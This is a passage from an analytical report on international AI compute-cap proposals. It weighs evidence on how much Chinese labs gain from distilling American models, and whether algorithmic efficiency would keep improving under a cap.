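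Monitoring researchers would be less useful if AI did the research. According to the MIRI paper, governments would then have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which is more intrusive. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up this research, the problem may arise soon.

The AI Futures Project's plan drew the opposite criticism for its openness. In the online discussion of its announcement, one reader objected that scientists would remain free to publish a method efficient enough to make superintelligence possible on modest hardware, which would make limits on giant data centres useless. One of the plan's authors replied that a ban on sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to a ban if it gained enough political support and its harms could be reduced.

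Another participant asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method. Each could use it without the other finding out. Keeping the method secret would keep it from thousands of followers, but it might destroy trust between the two countries that matter most.

Under "Plan A*", a compromise from the same discussion, governments would let methods improve but severely limit the supply of computing power, which would also slow research. Its proposer thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Followers would keep access to new ideas but would struggle to get chips.

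### Who would sign?

As Alexander notes, China is losing the race, so it has an obvious reason to accept Plan A, which would enforce a tie. That tie also makes the plan hard to sell to American politicians who think the US lead matters most. Scher and colleagues list losing that lead among the drawbacks of their own agreement. Kokotajlo argues that Americans should want a deal anyway, because without one they might lose control of their own AI, or lose their democracy to whoever controls it.

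A July 2026 column in Semafor, a news site, compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly put humanity above politics and greed. Kokotajlo told the columnist that his group had aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and hoped others would turn it into something more compelling. Alexander defends Plan A by arguing that governments look for a ready plan in a crisis, so someone should write one beforehand.

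Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at 5–20%. Kokotajlo has since revised his estimate, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Even if governments did adopt the plan, he sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. On the original figures, the chance that governments adopt Plan A and the world then avoids catastrophe is only about 4–17%.

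Scher and colleagues give no probability for their agreement. They write that the political will for it didn't exist in 2025 and suggest getting there in stages. The United States and China would first exchange information, then warn each other before large training runs, and only later accept binding limits. Starting this way is easier, but it leaves followers free to advance in the meantime. Each year of delay also adds to the number of chips inspectors would have to find.

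Kokotajlo no longer thinks the United States has to wait for China. He proposes that it regulate its own companies first, for example by requiring them to use at least 80% of their compute to serve customers, and then invite China to do the same. Like ChinaTalk, he expects an American slowdown to slow China too. If they are right, a cap on the leaders alone could provide some of the time needed to negotiate a cap for everyone.

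## How much followers gain from the leaders' work

The catch-up equation does not show how much of a follower's speed comes from the leader. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that computing power alone would put Chinese companies about 13 months behind the leading American labs, and that distillation shortens that gap by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk considers this the best work on the question so far and built its own estimate on it.

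### Turning computing power into months

The leading American labs have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. IFP looked at how capabilities rose with compute in the past and worked out how long a lead this advantage should give.

A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months. At that rate, a lab with R times its rival's compute should lead by

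3.25 × log₂ R months.

80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips. That is two doublings, or 6.5 months, which leaves an American lead of 6.5 months. That remaining lead is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI measured.

The conversion assumes that progress continues at its past speed, a factor of 16 every 13 months, or about thirteenfold a year, from larger training runs and better methods together. Suppose a follower has passed a frozen leader and has no stronger model to distil, so it must make up the lost factor of four by itself. That takes 6.5 months if its effective compute still grows thirteenfold a year, about nine months if it grows sixfold, and about 15 months if it grows threefold. The 6.5 months may therefore understate how much time distillation saves a follower when everyone has slowed down.

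IFP based its estimate of the gains from distillation on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model in early 2025. ChinaTalk calls this evidence useful but scarce, and says other estimates are roughly similar but vary a good deal.

The compute ratio is uncertain too. American officials say that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. DeepSeek doesn't say in its technical report which chips it used. If Chinese labs have more chips than outsiders think, more of their success comes from compute and less from distillation.

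The table applies the 3.25-month rule to three compute ratios. The last two columns subtract the actual American lead from the lead that compute alone would give.

| American compute advantage | Lead from compute alone | Left to explain if the real lead is 6.5 months | Left to explain if it is 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 0.8 months |
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 4 months |
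| 32 times | 16.3 months | 9.8 months | 7.3 months |

The nine-month column uses ChinaTalk's estimate of the real lead, which includes unreleased American models. ChinaTalk also suspects that China gains more than 6.5 months from American work. Together, these claims are hard to reconcile with IFP's estimate that compute alone would give a 13-month lead. If the real lead is nine months, then distillation, copied methods, cheaper data and China's own efficiency together reduce IFP's figure by only four months. ChinaTalk can be right on both points only if compute alone would give a lead of more than 15 months.

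Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington gives a similar proportion but fewer months. He estimates in the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* that the gap, now three to six months, could almost double without distillation.

### Inventing, copying and training on rivals' answers

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by using its compute more efficiently. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

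Improvements that everyone shares don't change the tenfold gap, so Epoch AI looked for approaches that help poor labs more than rich ones. It considered inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs.

Labs with few chips have some advantages as inventors. They need efficient methods more urgently, and they can try risky ideas because they lose less when a run fails. In testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, Chan described several Chinese inventions that save compute. DeepSeek's "sparse attention" reduces the compute a model needs to handle long texts, and another Chinese lab, Z.ai, has adopted it. Moonshot has developed a different design that can take in up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once.

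But rich labs can run more experiments, and some inventions save more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI notes that the modern language model, scaling laws and the reasoning model all came from OpenAI and Google. Chinese labs also publish many of their inventions, so American labs can use them too.

Copying methods works in both directions for the same reason. Epoch AI also doubts that copying is powerful enough to replace ten times the compute. It cites a study of ordinary companies, which found that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2–3%. That is a real benefit, but far too small to close such a gap. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could simply copy what worked elsewhere.

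Training on rivals' outputs helps only the follower, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that this distillation makes the tenfold gap several times smaller but does not close it. By the 3.25-month rule, a threefold saving in compute is worth about five months and a sixfold saving about eight, so IFP's estimate of 6.5 months falls in the middle. However, Epoch AI's and IFP's estimates are not independent, because both rely on the R1 experiments.

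### What a student model keeps

DeepSeek used R1, its first well-known reasoning model, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. It trained them on about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or four billion tokens in total. Epoch AI compares the smaller models with R1 on AIME (a hard mathematics competition), MATH (mostly easier competition problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions).

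| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The benefit of distillation depends heavily on the test. The 7-billion-parameter student reaches 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only about 70% on AIME and GPQA. Epoch AI found that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH.

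These scores show how close the students came to their teacher, but not how well they would have scored without it. The Hindustan Times cites a study reporting that a small model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 answers from the company's strongest model.

The R1 results are an imperfect guide to how much Chinese labs gain from distilling Claude or ChatGPT. DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could see all of its reasoning, whereas American labs hide their models' reasoning. DeepSeek was also training small models with a lot of room to improve, while Chinese labs now want to improve large models that are only months behind the American ones. But these labs have collected far more than four billion tokens, so it is hard to say whether the R1 results overstate or understate how much distillation helps them.

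Epoch AI's evidence on broader abilities comes partly from Olmo 3, an American open model. It beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. Training compute for models of the same size is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so distillation would be worth at most 8.4 months.

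But a comparison of training tokens leaves out the work of producing the training text. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that his team used millions of hours of chip time to generate synthetic data. A company that buys answers from Anthropic to train its model uses Anthropic's chips to generate them, and Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute" for anyone who can't get enough chips.

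OpenAI's small models give another hint of how much followers gain. OpenAI distilled GPT-5 mini from GPT-5, and the smaller model plausibly has several times fewer parameters. Yet people who compared the two models' answers preferred GPT-5's only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI warns that this comparison makes the small model look better than it is, because it does much worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

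### What the leading companies disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms of service by training on Claude's answers. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google published their own accusations the same month. Wildeford and Bearman write in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that OpenAI reported Chinese actors were trying to recreate its whole training process. Toner (2026) cited all three companies' accusations in testimony to the US Senate.

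A second Anthropic report, in September, described a much larger effort. The Hindustan Times reports that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba alone collected more than 151 million of them in three months, according to 80,000 Hours.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Disclosed in 2026 | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies acceptable to Chinese censors |
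| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February | Coding, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February | Coding by autonomous agents, use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | September | Software engineering, long tasks |

Lambert estimates from the February numbers that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange, compared with about 20 billion in the dataset used to teach Olmo 3 by example. He thinks the data MiniMax and Moonshot collected could noticeably improve a model, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's messages would come to about 1.5 trillion tokens, though nobody outside the two companies knows how long they were.

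The number of messages measures how hard a company tried but doesn't show how much it gained. Lambert says researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher model's answers, for reasons that are hard to predict. Wildeford and Bearman want the American government to sanction the companies involved but concede that the size of the benefit is "unclear and disputed".

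Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these accusations. The Chinese companies undercut its prices, and Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation "to secure our lead", as AI Under Heaven reports. In its essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic urges the United States "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". Both the counts and the judgment about which company was behind each account come from Anthropic's records.

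Some evidence doesn't depend on the accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents describe researchers and companies using American models to write training data for Qwen and other Chinese systems. Most of this seems to concern smaller, specialised models, so it is better evidence of how common distillation is than of how it affects China's best models.

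Other researchers compare models' writing habits, since a model that learns from another tends to pick up its favourite words. These comparisons suggest that DeepSeek once trained on text from OpenAI's models and later switched to Google's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight this evidence deserves. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on text from DeepSeek.

Ahmed reports that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. The Chinese government has rejected the distillation accusations and threatened countermeasures if Washington uses them to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Chinese officials were more conciliatory in a private meeting in July. The Straits Times reports that they called distillation a standard technique and said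 they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property.

A commentary from Fudan University responds to the accusation by criticizing the accusers. It points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about suspected distillers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded to work on safety. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, by a writer who visited most of the leading Chinese labs, objects that people in Washington now talk as if every Chinese lab distilled, although Anthropic's February report named only three.

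Most of these answers address whether distillation is legitimate or important. They mostly don't dispute Anthropic's message counts, but those counts can't show that distillation is important.

### Learning from one's own attempts

Lambert and Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, doubt that distillation is what keeps Chinese labs close to the frontier. Millidge says Zyphra distils too, because it is much cheaper than paying people to write examples. But he thinks the big improvements come from a later stage of training, which a lab has to do for itself.

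In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model practises on automatically checked tasks, and training makes successful approaches more likely. The model has to learn from its own attempts because the aim is to correct its habits. A solution by Claude may take steps that the model would never have tried. Lambert adds that producing these attempts uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so another company's answers can't replace that compute.

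Distilled examples help at the start of reinforcement learning, because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward and learns nothing. Suppose a model solves one in a thousand problems of some kind without distilled examples and one in fifty with them. On average, it needs 1,000 attempts for its first success without the examples and 50 with them, so they save 95% of the work at the beginning. The saving shrinks as the model improves.

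Millidge argues that labs can do without this help. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of reasoning. That version was less efficient and behaved a little oddly, but it worked. A lab can also let its model try each problem many times, train it on the correct answers, and repeat. Or it can hire Chinese mathematicians and programmers to write examples, much as American labs pay experts to do.

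CNAS (2026), the think tank that published Scharre's projections, answers that the two stages strengthen each other, so a small early advantage can grow. A model that has learned from good examples solves more of the practice problems, so it learns from harder ones and finds better strategies. Developers can then use its solutions to train a better starting model.

The sceptics' description of training is compatible with IFP's estimate. IFP asks how much compute distillation saves, while Millidge asks where the new abilities come from. A model that learns from a stronger one still has to do its own training, but it may need far less of it. That saving would matter to Chinese labs because they are short of compute.

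They disagree more about what would happen if distillation stopped. Millidge doesn't think this would hold Chinese labs back much, since they could switch to the alternatives he lists. If IFP is right that distillation adds 6.5 months, then the better these alternatives work, the less of that the labs would lose. None of the evidence so far shows how well the alternatives would work at the scale of a frontier model.

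The growing importance of reinforcement learning is also inconclusive. It means that a lab must do more of its own training, which supports the sceptics, but also that leaders use more compute to discover good solutions, which followers can then study with little compute of their own.

Lambert disputes the idea that a student model can't overtake its teacher. In 2024, Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was better than its larger model, Opus, and he thinks much of the improvement came from distilling Opus well. A rival wouldn't have Anthropic's full access to Opus, but the example suggests that a follower might use a capped leader's models to build somewhat better ones.

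### What the new defences can test

In the second half of 2026, the American labs made distillation much harder. Anthropic reports a 90–99% cut in harvested data, and ChinaTalk cites OpenAI's claim that testers who used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts now succeed in under 1%. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation. The Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue, which suggests that its concern is sincere, although it might also accept that loss to weaken cheaper competitors.

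The remaining data might still be useful. If distillers lost 90% of the 180 million messages in Anthropic's September report, they would have 18 million left, more than in the whole February disclosure. If they lost 99%, they would have 1.8 million left, or 18 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each, which is over four times what DeepSeek used to train the R1 students. However, each message is probably less useful than before because it contains less of the model's reasoning. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

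If the defences hold, changes in the gap between leaders and followers will partly show whether followers depend on leaders. IFP's figures imply that the gap would widen from 6.5 months towards 13, while Millidge would expect it to change little.

The first models that show the full effect will probably appear in 2027. A lag can't grow by more than one month per month, even if the follower makes no progress. If Chinese labs improved at half their old speed, the lag would take 13 months to grow from 6.5 months to 13 months. They can also use data they have already stored, and a new training run takes about three months.

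Several measurements from before the defences can serve as a baseline. Epoch AI put the average gap at seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on its tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The gap narrowed while the large distillation campaigns were under way, which fits the dependence view, but better Chinese research or more rented chips could also explain it.

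The first estimates since then are hard to interpret. Ahmed reported in November that Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and that the gap might grow to nine. If it grew that much within a few months, Chinese progress would have almost stopped, and the loss of distillation could not plausibly cause that so quickly. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, had reportedly delayed its releases because it could rent fewer chips. American companies are also building enormous data centres, which may widen the gap with or without distillation.

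Comparing Chinese companies would help separate these causes. ByteDance's founder has banned the company's AI lab from distilling other developers' models, while Alibaba appears to have distilled more than anyone. If Alibaba loses ground to ByteDance in 2027 despite similar access to chips, the loss of distillation is a likely reason.

Comparing skills would also help separate the effect of the defences from that of a chip shortage. The defences hide reasoning, which matters most in fields like mathematics, and they protect programming less well. A chip shortage should slow progress in both. If the gap widens much more in mathematics than in programming, the defences probably caused at least part of the change.

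A single new model can shift the measured gap by months, because companies release models only every few weeks or months, as scaling01 points out. *How far behind are open models?* reduces this effect by taking many measurements instead of one. It sets target scores five percentage points apart on each benchmark and records how long after the first closed model an open model reached each target. Researchers should include private benchmarks, since distilled models may do especially well on the public tests their developers aimed at.

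Even a clear result would only show how much followers gain from distillation. Under the defences, they could still learn from the leaders through papers, hired researchers and second-hand datasets. If the gap hardly changes, followers may still depend on the leaders in these other ways. A cap would also differ from the defences, which keep followers away from both old and new models, because it would leave the old models on sale and prevent better ones.

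The effect may also fade. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some Chinese labs had distilled Claude instead of building their own infrastructure "just to be fast". If those labs now build it, the gap could widen in 2027 and narrow again later, so researchers would have to keep measuring the gap for well over a year.

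## Whether training efficiency keeps improving under a compute cap

The estimates of how soon a follower would reach a halted leader assume that training efficiency keeps improving at its past rate, but a compute cap could end that. If researchers need ever larger training runs to find better methods, a cap slows the followers as well as the leaders. If they can find and use better methods on small machines, followers need less computing power each year to match the capped models, and everyone's models keep improving under the cap.

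Pilz and colleagues also count cheaper chips as a gain in efficiency. Chips may well keep getting cheaper under a cap, so the open question is whether software, meaning algorithms and training data, would keep improving too.

### What 36 innovations cost to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett of MIRI asked how much computing power researchers had used to develop the methods behind two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett listed 36 innovations that the two companies used in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

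For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. He also noted how many operations per second the researchers' hardware could perform. The transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations. Most of these produce the same result as an older method but faster, so a brief test is enough. But a brief test can still need a lot of hardware. One method for spreading training over many chips needed the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

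Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. About half would have been possible if each project had been limited to the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. The share was also about half under a limit of eight H100s per project. He concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

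These hypothetical caps on research are far stricter than anything politicians are discussing. They are also stricter than MIRI's draft agreement, which allows single training runs of up to 10^24 operations. Each of the 36 projects in Barnett's list used less than that in total, and 24 used less than 10^22, the level below which the draft requires no permission. The limit on training runs would have stopped none of them, which helps explain why the draft also bans some kinds of research outright.

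Barnett's totals could be too low or too high as estimates of the compute these innovations required. They leave out failed experiments and later tests on bigger models, so the researchers actually used more compute. But they had plenty of chips and little reason to save compute, so they might have managed with less under a cap. Hardware figures are missing for 13 innovations, including ten of the twelve that used the most operations, so the estimated share that could have been developed under the eight-chip limit is probably too high. A team could get around part of that limit by running its chips for longer, since eight H100s can perform 10^23 operations in about a year.

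The count also gives every innovation equal weight, although the transformer mattered far more than most of the others. So half of the innovations may account for much more or much less than half of the progress. And the list covers only pretraining at companies that publish their methods, although developers are using more and more compute for later training such as reinforcement learning.

The past may also be a poor guide because research is using more compute. Barnett left out nine innovations that needed almost no compute and found that the operations used per project grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38) among the rest. The hardware used per project grew 2.14-fold a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. If both trends continue, the median project in this group will use 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s in 2028. A cap of 10^24 operations per project would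 then rule out half of the group. At the same rate of growth, a cap of 10^26 would not rule out half until about 2033. However, these trends measure how much compute researchers used, and researchers with more chips tend to use more of them whether or not they need to.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The value of a method can depend on how much compute its user has. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot in large runs but helps little or even does harm in small ones. They measure a method's benefit by its compute-equivalent gain, the compute needed to reach a given performance without the method divided by the compute needed with it, so a gain of 2 means the method halves the compute needed.

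The University of Chicago team tested several methods on two small copies of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each model trained for 50,000 steps on the same text. The researchers checked how many steps a model with each new method needed to match the final result of the model without it.

| Method | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network stable) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
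| Rotary embeddings (encode the distance between words) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (uses a chip's memory better) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each word consults only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and his colleagues class the first three methods as compute-independent and the last two as compute-dependent. The results fit those labels only loosely. Gains from the compute-independent methods shrank in the larger model, while the compute-dependent methods went from harmful to roughly neutral. The published figures are also inconsistent, because the larger model ended with a lower error with either compute-dependent method than without it, which by the paper's own definition should give a gain above 1. Comparing two models this close in size tells us little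 about frontier models.

Published results from larger models better support the distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent methods. From these results, Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 20- to 50-fold efficiency gain for the transformer and a 7- to 11-fold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Both methods are compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods each give less than a twofold gain. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress but not stop it.

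FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 with the same number of operations. A cap on operations does not discourage such a method, and a cap on the number of chips makes it more valuable.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a stronger dependence on scale. They tried to find out which better algorithms had made training language models an estimated 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The well-known innovations they removed from a small transformer accounted for less than a factor of ten. They estimated from other papers that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten, which left most of the improvement unexplained.

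They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older kind of language model, at a range of sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. This happens when the two follow scaling laws with different exponents. Suppose the avoidable part of the error falls with compute C as

LSTM: a × C^(−α), transformer: b × C^(−β), with β greater than α.

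The compute that a transformer saves over an LSTM then grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/β), so larger runs save more.

Developers of notable models increased their training compute about 4.1-fold a year. By Gundlach's figures, a developer that did this without changing its transformer design would still seem to improve its algorithms by 63% a year when its models are compared with LSTMs. Its algorithms would show no progress when compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size. Under a fixed ceiling on training compute, the apparent 63% annual gain would also drop to zero once the developer reached the ceiling.

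Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributes another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The first version of the paper gave 91%, for larger runs, and *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* still has that figure. For a very small developer using 10^16 operations, the total gain over a decade might be only 20-fold, or about 35% a year. Gundlach and his colleagues conclude that limits on compute "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress", which is nearly the opposite of Barnett's conclusion.

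The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so applying their results to the runs they are meant to explain means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this "heroically extrapolating". The article considers it plausible that efficiency gains depend on scale, but notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most progress comes from scaling up. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, had looked for changes in the exponents and judged their effect negligible.

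### Finding a method and profiting from it

Barnett and Gundlach can both be right, because Barnett measures the compute needed to develop an innovation and Gundlach measures how much the innovation helps at different scales. Developing the transformer took fewer operations than training GPT-2, so Barnett's cap would have allowed it. But most of the transformer's benefit appeared in training runs that each used hundreds of times more compute than all the original experiments combined. Researchers under such a cap could have discovered the transformer but would have got only a small part of that benefit.

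They might also have overlooked it, because a method like sparse attention looks like a mistake in a small model, and a team that can't run a larger test may drop it. Conversely, according to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many innovations look good in small models and fail in big ones. A cap makes both errors harder to correct because it limits large tests.

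Followers suffer less from this while they are below the cap, because the leaders have already tested the current methods in large runs. But followers still lose the next generation of methods, which developers could prove only in larger runs.

However, a follower that already uses transformers can't get the 352-fold saving again, so it needs new savings to match a frozen leader with a tenth of its compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, all improvements other than the transformer amount to only about a factor of ten between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, better algorithms alone would take roughly a decade to make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier, so they must have had other help, probably including better data.

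Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data. Developers used to train on raw text from the web, but now they filter it heavily and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), tested the idea in small models by separating improvements in model design from improvements in data. They compared designs from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from 2024, and datasets from a collection of about nine billion tokens to the much larger and better filtered ones of 2025. The improvements in data contributed more. Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on model design hardly mattered, and a small-scale test would miss the gains that Gundlach describes.

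If data is the main source of efficiency gains, a cap on training compute has less effect on followers, who can filter text without a record-size training run. A limit on research compute could still reduce the supply of synthetic text, because generating it takes chips. Distillation can save even more compute, though it does little to improve the strongest models. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's ability for about 3% of the training compute.

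### How fast efficiency improves

Estimates of the yearly gain from better software differ by more than a factor of twenty. The last column shows how long each would take to cut the compute needed for a given ability to a tenth. A follower with a tenth of the compute of a leader that has stopped advancing would need the same amount of time to catch up without cheaper chips or a bigger budget.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it measures | Time for a tenfold saving |
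|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | Not given | Known pretraining methods, 2012–2023 | 37 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 25 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 2x to 50x | Benchmark ability, without distilled models | 15 months |
| Epoch AI's overall guess | 10x | 2x to 50x | All training | 12 months |
| Scher | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x | Catching up with an existing level | 7 to 10 months |

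The threefold estimate comes from a statistical model of how well hundreds of language models predict text. It leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. It also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any one time, which is plainly false and could bias the result substantially.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper by Ho and others, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index instead. It assumes that

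ability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of the software. An increase in b over time is progress. To separate b from the effect of compute, the researchers need k, which they took from just 12 Llama models, and the result is very sensitive to it. The formula also assumes that software helps equally at every scale. The researchers discuss what would happen if better software changed k as well, in which case a fixed amount of compute would gain less for a small developer than for a large one.

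In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, measured something closer to what a follower does. He took a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, found the first model to reach it, and recorded each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. He repeated this for other scores. The training compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by about 60-fold in an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most. His best guess, which takes other evidence into account, is 20-fold.

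For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about 7.5 months after its Qwen2.5-72B, did better on most tests and took about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, training efficiency improves about 40-fold a year.

Scher's rate may be higher partly because he includes distilled models, which the Rosetta Stone paper tries to exclude. He includes them because real followers distil from stronger models. His rate therefore fits a follower that is catching up to a leader that has stopped improving, and a lower rate fits the follower's progress after it catches up.

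A reader of Scher's article argued that the method can't be reliable because its rates for single scores ranged from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, and far higher with Grok 4 included. The reader also suspected that wasteful early models such as Grok 3 had inflated the result. When Scher recalculated without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, the average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. Scher and the reader both accept that newer models may do well partly because developers train them for the tests. Their forecasts for the following year were still close, with Scher expecting a 20-fold saving and the reader about 13-fold.

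The highest rate in Scher's main results, about 30,000-fold a year, is based on only seven months of data, starting with Grok 3. For two lower scores that Scher could track for more than two years, the rate was about 9- to 11-fold a year. The first model to reach a level often uses more compute than necessary, and the next few improve on it easily. The lower rates may therefore be a better estimate of how fast efficiency would improve during a long freeze.

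A high rate of improvement would be a problem for MIRI's own draft. If training methods became 20 times as efficient each year, the draft's compute ceiling would have to fall to a hundredth of its starting level in about 18 months instead of just over four years.

All these estimates come from a period when developers kept increasing their compute, so they don't show what happens when the increase stops. Any slowdown in efficiency gains might also take time to appear. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years after the growth in compute does. Observers could see efficiency rise quickly in the first year of a cap and wrongly conclude that the cap had no effect on it.

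### When AI systems do the research

People have done most of the research so far, but if AI systems take over that work, a limit on research compute also limits the number of researchers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a scenario in which a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Together, the 30 systems do as much thinking in a year as 900 people. If the government cut the company's research chips to a fifth and the number of AI systems fell in proportion, they would do as much thinking as 180 people. The same cut would leave human researchers with fewer experiments to run but would not reduce their number.

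A ceiling on the size of training runs might make the leader's algorithms improve faster than before, because the leader could use the chips it no longer needs for a giant run to run more automated AI researchers. Sanderson and colleagues expect automated search to be especially good at finding methods that work at small scale, because it can test many of them with little compute. They think the companies with the most chips would find the most methods. Followers would benefit to the extent that these methods leaked.

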